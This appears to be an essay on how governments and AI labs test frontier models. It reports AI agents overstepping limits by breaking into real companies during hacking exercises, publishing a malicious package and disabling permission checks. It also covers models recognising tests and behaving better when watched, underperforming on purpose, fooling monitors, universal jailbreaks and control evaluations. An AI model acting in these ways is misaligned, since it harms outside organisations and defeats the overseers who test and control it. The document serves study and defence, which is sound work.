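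Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords at one and finding login details in public files for the other two. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company. Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

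Anthropic already tested models for reckless behavior before release and had reported milder cases. But it acknowledges that it had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The exercises themselves presumably didn't reveal the problem either, because they measured only whether a model could capture the flag. A run that attacked the wrong company would have been recorded only as a failure to capture it.

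The break-ins went unnoticed for months:

| Model | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models | April at the earliest | July 24 | Up to three months or so |
| Gemini | May | Late July | Two to three months |

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone thought to look, although the first search also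 missed the January incident.

Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, said she was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of live monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Irregular's explanation is that a hacking exercise fills the logs with attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything. The break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a batch of 3,000 runs would probably contain none.

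The OpenAI incident also involved coordination between agents, which tests of a single agent can't reveal. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic has since started adding multi-agent scenarios to its own tests.

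The companies disagree about whether the models were at fault. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it didn't consider Gemini's behavior misalignment and pointed out that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Irregular also thinks the main incident reveals little about any particular model. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure, but changed its mind in September after replaying them. Mythos 5 continued its attack when researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

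Anthropic's replays are also a reason for caution about models that stop by themselves. The company's internal research model had ended its attack after recognizing a real company, but when researchers replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5% of the replays. Gemini may be more dependable, but three incidents in which it stopped are too few to show that. This matters for future testing because a company that blames only the internet connection may close it without writing any new tests of the model.

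### Repairing the example but not the class

Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as simulations and ran them on eight of its models. The first was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. The second was a programming task that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a closed environment. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

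| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the closed environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

If Anthropic had recreated only the OpenAI incident, all eight models would have passed. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test worked, but it was too specific to reveal the related failures in the other two columns. Similarly, someone who looked only at attempts to leave a closed environment would conclude that Mythos 5.1 had no problem, even though it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking exercises.

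The exact rates are less reliable than the difference between the columns. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake, so recognizing the test could have affected the results.

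These simulations compare related failures, not the same model before and after a repair. The Opus 4.7 incident shows more directly how a narrow repair could pass a retest. The model had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When researchers replayed parts of the attack unchanged, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate was 67% when they added a record showing that the business had existed for years, 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, and zero when the operator gave a forceful instruction.

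Adding one instruction would be enough to pass a retest of this incident, but the model might attack again if the designer of the next exercise forgot that instruction. To find out whether a company has fixed the general failure, testers would need to leave out the instruction, change the target and set tasks other than hacking.

Testers face the same problem with attacks on safeguards, because a real attacker isn't limited to a fixed list and can adjust after seeing why an attempt failed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attackers put in far more effort than a casual user would, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. But a government that wants to know whether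 safeguards would stop a determined criminal should give much more weight to the adaptive test than to the fixed list.

### What fixed tests are good for

Known-failure tests are still worth running, because old failures come back. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a test for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The company ran 12 scenarios five times each on eleven models going back to the Claude 4 series. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and its successor, Mythos 5, about 4.0. The next version, Mythos 5.1, scored 1.6. If Anthropic had been running those 60 simulations on every new model, it could have noticed the increase before releasing Mythos 5.

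The comparison works because every model was tested on the same scenarios. If the testers had written new ones each time, they couldn't have told whether a difference in results came from the models or the scenarios. Fixed tests are also easy to repeat, because experts have to design the scenarios and grading rules only once, and a computer can then do most of the testing.

But developers can see a decline on a fixed test and still not act on it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of finding a way around the obstacle. The second version's training left these out, and it did slightly worse on the company's existing safety tests. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and the gap in test results was within the variation between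 earlier runs. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

More repetitions can reduce the part of this variation that comes from sampling. The margin of error on a failure rate is up to about 8 percentage points with 150 runs and about 2.5 with 1,500. Since a fixed test is easy to repeat, a government should run it enough times to detect the smallest decline it would act on.

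### What the remedies cost

Keeping test questions secret protects against leaks but makes mistakes in them harder to find. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, and many flawed problems still got through. A secret test could have just as many flaws, and a company that failed it would struggle to show that the questions were wrong. The questions also become less secure with use, because unless the company hands over the model itself, testers have to send them to the company's servers, where its staff could read them.

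Testers can replace some of the questions in each round and keep the rest for comparison. If a model gives safe answers to 90% of 200 old questions but only 75% of 200 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If older models scored the same on both sets, the newer model's training probably included the old questions or others very like them. Experts have to keep writing new questions and checking that they are as difficult as the old ones. Changing only the details of each question isn't enough to detect a repair that works only for questions of that type. Reynolds recommends checking whether a result holds for a new family of questions, built on a different template.

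NIST (2026) is building a shared platform for testing AI models on unreleased data. Its AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July, lets outside organizations contribute data and developers submit models. Taking part is voluntary. The program started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The tests so far cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genetic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so they don't measure dangerous abilities or safeguards. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data. The platform is a good way to keep test data from leaking, but somebody else would have to contribute the tests that matter for safety.

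One test of that kind, DualChem, appeared in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 unpublished questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI after the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

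DualChem covers a risk that governments care about, but it was slow to make. Scale and the government published this first test about 20 months after announcing their partnership. A score of 67% also doesn't show whether a beginner could make a dangerous substance with the model's help. Finding that out would take an uplift study. And although the questions are secret, they are a fixed list about chemistry. They could show that a later model had become more willing to answer such questions, but not that it had started breaking into companies.

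Open-ended red-teaming can find failures that nobody has listed, but it takes weeks of skilled work, and a second team may find fewer failures only because it is less skilled. Giving each team the same number of days and a few planted faults to find would make the results easier to compare.

Reading the transcripts of earlier tests can reveal failures that the tests weren't designed to measure, as it did in July. But people can't do most of this reading. Even after an automated scan, Anthropic's wider search left 9.2 million transcripts to review. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need more than 380 years to read them, and some of the runs with break-ins lasted over ten hours.

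AI models can read the records, but they also make mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software package attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The records may also be false. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the OpenAI incident were spoofed. Testers should therefore compare transcripts with other evidence, such as network logs, which could have shown the connections to the real internet.

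When one company reports an incident, all the others can test their models for the same failure. Anthropic has made its three simulations a standard part of its testing before release. They draw on incidents at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in AISI's tests. Testing for reported failures takes much less work than searching for new ones from scratch, but it always comes after the first harm. It also depends on companies reporting quickly. Google confirmed its May incidents only on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular says it had notified the developers.

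Old tests need regular checks too. Irregular points out that people keep registering new domain names, so a company invented for an exercise may later share its name with a real one. The firm now wants to review each exercise before every run. A government that keeps the same hacking tests for years would also have to review them before each run.

### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose a government can spend 100 tester-days on each model in each round. It has a list of 40 known failures, and each has a 10% chance of having returned since the last round. Checking for one takes half a day and detects it 90% of the time if it has returned. The model also has 20 new failures that an open search could find. Because the easiest ones turn up first, d days of searching find an average of

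20(1 − e^(−d/100))

new failures. All of these figures are illustrative.

| Days checking known failures | Days of open search | Returned failures found | New failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Checking the whole list once takes 20 days and finds 3.6 returned failures on average (40 × 0.1 × 0.9). An open search would have found only 1.6 more new failures in that time, so the first check is worth the time. A second check finds less than half a failure more on average, while an open search would have found two new ones in the same time. Using the whole budget to check known failures gives by far the worst result, even though the testers could report that they had checked every item five times.

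The testers can do slightly better by keeping records of which failures tend to return. Suppose half of the 40 failures have an 18% chance of returning and the other half only 2%. If the testers check only the likelier half, they spend 10 days and find 3.2 returned failures. In the remaining 90 days of open search they find 11.9 new ones, for a total of 15.1. This example treats every failure as equally serious. A returned failure might do more harm because attackers already know about it, but even counting it double wouldn't quite justify checking the less likely half every time.

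The list will also grow from 40 failures to 150 in ten rounds if the testers add about 11 new ones each round, and checking it once will then take 75 of the 100 days. The testers would have to automate more of the checks or drop the failures that have gone longest without recurring, with a small risk that one of those will return unnoticed.

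## Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test by accident, because its training teaches it a lot about evaluations, whereas Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect an emissions test. If the model behaves better than usual when it recognises a test, testers get a favourable result that doesn't apply to real use, however often they repeat the test.

### How a test gives itself away

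Many tests are easy to recognise as tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real conversations and examined its reasoning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Invented scenarios can be unrealistic in subtler ways. For example, a fictional company may have no old emails or half-finished work, and its only unprotected password file may be exactly where a dishonest employee would look.

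GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled about 5% of real conversations as evaluations, mostly because users were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

When a model recognizes a test, claims about its ability are weakened less than claims about its behavior. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. Recognition can still make ability scores too high or too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would make it look better at research than it was. A model could also fail on purpose. Claims about behavior are affected more because they concern what a model chooses to do, and that choice may depend on whether it thinks the situation is real.

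### How well models recognize tests

An early study by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from evaluations. The usual score for this task is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

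Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, with help from researchers at AISI. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 newer transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. The transcripts and questions differed from those of 2025, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

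Small choices in the method can also change the ranking. All the models Li and colleagues checked, whichever company made them, rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. A model may therefore seem good at recognising tests partly because of which other models wrote the real conversations in the sample.

These studies asked the models directly, so they show what a model can recognize once somebody raises the question. OpenAI also measured what GPT-5.2 brought up in its own reasoning:

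| Measure | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | At least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| Reasoned that someone was testing its alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognized private tests as easily as public ones. Keeping questions secret therefore doesn't hide the fact that they are test questions.

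Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it judges to be real and in none it judges to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it misbehaves in 0.01% of tests, and 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of showing no misbehaviour. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.95% of real conversations, which is 95 times the rate in testing.

Newer models mention testing more often. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 51%. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates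 of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model recognised the evaluation so often and Apollo had so little time.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. An AI investigator reviews audit transcripts with tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a second AI judges whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the audit's results.

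Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise them.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

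A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats detecting a test and responding to it as separate things to measure. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model takes the task to be a test while keeping the task itself the same.

The easiest way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days'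 work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's purpose-built tasks and then cheated on a flawed public programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, as one would expect from a model that has learned to avoid recognisable traps.

OpenAI found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap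 between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

The two results may be compatible, because the line peralice added announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour. A tester who wants to know how much recognising a test matters should therefore try several wordings, including some that name the objective.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change its awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. They find a pattern of activity that differs between tests and real use, then suppress or strengthen it while the model runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks this method on a model trained to add notes called type hints to its Python code in evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards "real use" reduced the hints. *Towards Understanding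 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With its awareness of testing suppressed, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when given the opportunity. Anthropic repeated this on Claude Opus 4.7 and found a somewhat larger increase in deception than in earlier models, but called the increase modest.

Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than one percentage point when they thought someone was observing their answers. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 break-in, evidence that the target was a real business made almost no difference either.

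So the effect depends heavily on the model and the task, and if peralice is right, it can appear between one version of a model and the next. A government can't measure it once and apply the result to later models.

### Whether stated suspicion can be trusted

Testers often read a model's written reasoning and discount runs where it mentions a possible test. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded cases where it found stated awareness of a test in either model, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

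A model's suspicion that it is being tested might still affect the results even if the model doesn't state it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated user who became dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. Yet a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated." In other transcripts, the same tool indicated that the model thought an environment was fake and that an opportunity to take an unauthorized action was a test. The model took the action anyway. These transcripts came mostly from an early version, and Anthropic picked them because its monitoring flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common this is.

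A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may also have little to do with its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites research by Knecht and colleagues that found stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. OpenAI has described how a model can correctly identify a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of one training run, OpenAI's researchers sometimes couldn't tell from the model's reasoning whether it thought it was being tested.

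This matters when a model misbehaves while describing the situation as fake in its reasoning. AISI saw Astra frequently consider that its situation might be fake while attacking simulated targets. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, these attacks are much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But AISI also noted that, in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

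If a model says it suspects a test, it therefore seems reasonable to trust a good result less, but not to discount a bad one. If the model doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned testing about as often in most safety tests as in real use, but adds that this doesn't show the model was unaware of being tested. This evidence may also become weaker, since OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models had.

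### Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts

Testing the public system from customer accounts, without telling the company, requires only black-box access. A government tester would need legal permission to use accounts that don't identify it, and legal protection from terms of service that restrict testing. Facchini's bias audits and the comparison that found altered models at 11 of 31 services both used this kind of access. They show that outsiders can detect biases and substitutions, but neither tested for dangerous behavior.

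An unannounced test prevents the company from preparing, but the model may still recognise it if the requests look like exam questions, even when they come from an anonymous account. The tester would have to write requests with the unfinished details of real work, perhaps over weeks, and include files that somebody has actually used.

The company may also notice the tester's accounts. If 100 accounts share 3,000 requests over 30 days, each sends only one a day, which is unremarkable. But if all 100 ask about dangerous chemicals, the company's monitoring should flag them. The company would be right to close the accounts, but that would end the test. Testing agents is also difficult because a deployed agent's tools act on the real world. The tester would have to supply its own websites and servers as targets and make sure the agent can't do damage elsewhere.

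### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replay method avoids most of the clues, because the new model only writes the next reply in a conversation that really happened. On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method has found at least one failure that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. OpenAI discovered this after release, and later showed that a replay would have revealed it beforehand.

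Its forecasts are less dependable. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. It predicted the calculator trick in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the replay was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

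Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model can't safely rerun commands on live systems. OpenAI has another AI model simulate the result of each command, using the original records and a copy of the code. When the simulator had this help, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Astra the figure was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This comparison isn't exact because a mix of models produced the original traffic, but replay may be getting easier to recognize as models improve.

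Data protection law would probably limit which conversations a government could use, whether it got the records itself or had the company run the replay under supervision. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. Some of the most serious misuse could be in the conversations it left out.

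Outsiders can use public conversations instead. OpenAI tested this on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. When comparing two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more 64% of the time. A government could do this today through an ordinary API, though the conversations are old and involve few agent tasks.

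### Sampling live traffic

Testers can measure what the model does for real users instead of staging tests. The company would draw a random sample of conversations, run the government's grading program on them inside its own systems, and hand over only the totals. This requires access to private records, a legal basis for processing them, and some way to check that the sample is random.

Companies already do something similar for themselves. Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a few other cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. All these cases together made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

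The 3/n rule suits this method well because the sample comes from real use. But the grader may miss some failures, such as a lie that only the model's reasoning reveals. The sample also excludes situations that users haven't yet created, and it reveals harmful failures only after the harm has happened.

In theory, a model could avoid detection in any sample by misbehaving very rarely, without recognising the test. To check whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic asked it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 tries, so current models seem unable to use this strategy unless someone gives them a method.

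### Claims that would survive near-perfect recognition

If models learn to spot every purpose-built test, a government tester could still show that a model has a dangerous ability, because completing a task without cheating demonstrates the ability even if the model knows it is being tested. Showing that a model lacks the ability would be harder, because it could fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

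Claims about safeguards outside the model would remain largely reliable even if the model recognised a test. The model's beliefs don't affect whether every request passes through a filter or how long staff take to close an abusive account. A successful attack still proves a weakness, but claims about the model's own refusals are less certain because it might refuse only in tests.

Testers could also tell the model to misbehave rather than rely on its good behavior. Vadlamani and colleagues describe "control evaluations," which measure whether monitoring catches a model trying to evade it. In Anthropic's version, the model does an ordinary job on a computer while secretly carrying out a harmful task, such as weakening a firewall. Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it. Such a result is valid even if the model recognizes the test,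 provided it tries its best to evade the monitor.

Testers could also still measure the rates of common failures in live traffic. They would lose most of their evidence that a model won't misbehave in a rare, high-stakes situation, such as a chance to switch off its own monitoring. Ordinary traffic contains few of these situations, so testers have to build them, and the model would recognise them as tests.

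Testers could still check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour in everyday use. They could take replayed conversations that the model treats as real, add a sentence to half of them saying that this is a test of its behaviour, and compare the results. If thousands of pairs showed no difference, a clean result on everyday tasks would be easier to believe, but testers would need a separate argument that the same holds when the stakes are high.

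## What government testers have found so far

AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, long enough to compare one generation with the next. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on studies of more than 30 systems. Together with AISI's 2026 results, the report is the closest thing to a public record of repeated government testing. But most comparisons are between different models, and AISI often also changed the test.

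### Safeguards

To test safeguards, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of requests it is supposed to refuse. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The attacks became harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, by trying to get them to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. AISI credits faster repair of known jailbreaks and additional layers of defense, such as live monitoring.

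AISI compared two different systems, which it doesn't name, rather than one system before and after a repair. The hours also depend on the attackers' skill, and a team with years of practice is presumably faster than it used to be, so the seven hours may understate the improvement. But only the first attacker has to spend that time, because others can reuse the finished attack. Expert hours became harder to interpret in February 2026, when AISI announced its automated attack on the best-defended systems. To continue the series, AISI would have to report times with and without that tool.

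Some defenses improved much more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said it took five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A government that tested only biological misuse would overestimate how well models are protected overall.

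More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks either. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. So a government can't skip testing a new model by assuming it is at least as secure as the last one.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also says that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. Attempts can't be converted into AISI's expert hours, so the two results don't form a single trend.

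### How long safeguards can keep an ability out of reach

Strong safeguards on a closed model matter less once an open-weight model can do the same things, because users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off its filters.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed models that perform about as well as a new open-weight one. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on its hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. It cautioned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

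Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that is good at hacking but has effective safeguards. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, criminals could download a model with similar abilities between May and August. A July retest might correctly find that the closed model's safeguards still work, even though criminals no longer need to get past them. A recurring program would therefore have to test open-weight models too, although their developers can do little about the results.

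### Hacking tests that models outgrew

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by completing a series of steps. Counting the completed steps lets testers see progress before any model reaches the end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company and has 32 steps. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

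AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results, along with those for GPT-5.5 and for a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. By December, AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the results for that range.

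| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
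| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI tested the two versions of Mythos Preview on the same range about a month apart, which is the closest example of a regular retest. The newer version succeeded in six of ten runs and the older one in three, but ten runs each are too few to establish that the newer version was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference.

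The December result is much clearer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had been reviewed and in which AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, by the same reasoning that sets a limit after a clean run. AISI ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol as a control, and it failed every time. Without the control, readers couldn't have told whether the Astra models had improved or the new range was easy.

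Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that the model had no safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. It was still a useful warning, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

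AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can do alone, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

That estimate allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while some runs on The Last Ones used up to 100 million. AISI has since found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. Better supporting software can have a similar effect. In one AISI experiment, reaching the same score with improved software took only about 13% as many tokens. An unchanged model could therefore score higher in July than in January because the testing method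 had improved. To distinguish better models from better testing, testers would have to run an old model again with the new method, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests before and after release

AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 AISI's alignment tests covered an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 and two models already in use, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. If testers find flaws before release, the company can still repair the model or hold it back.

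Testing many companies' models also lets a government notice trends that one developer might miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. That conclusion came from tests before release. Even tests at that stage may come late, because risks now emerge during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

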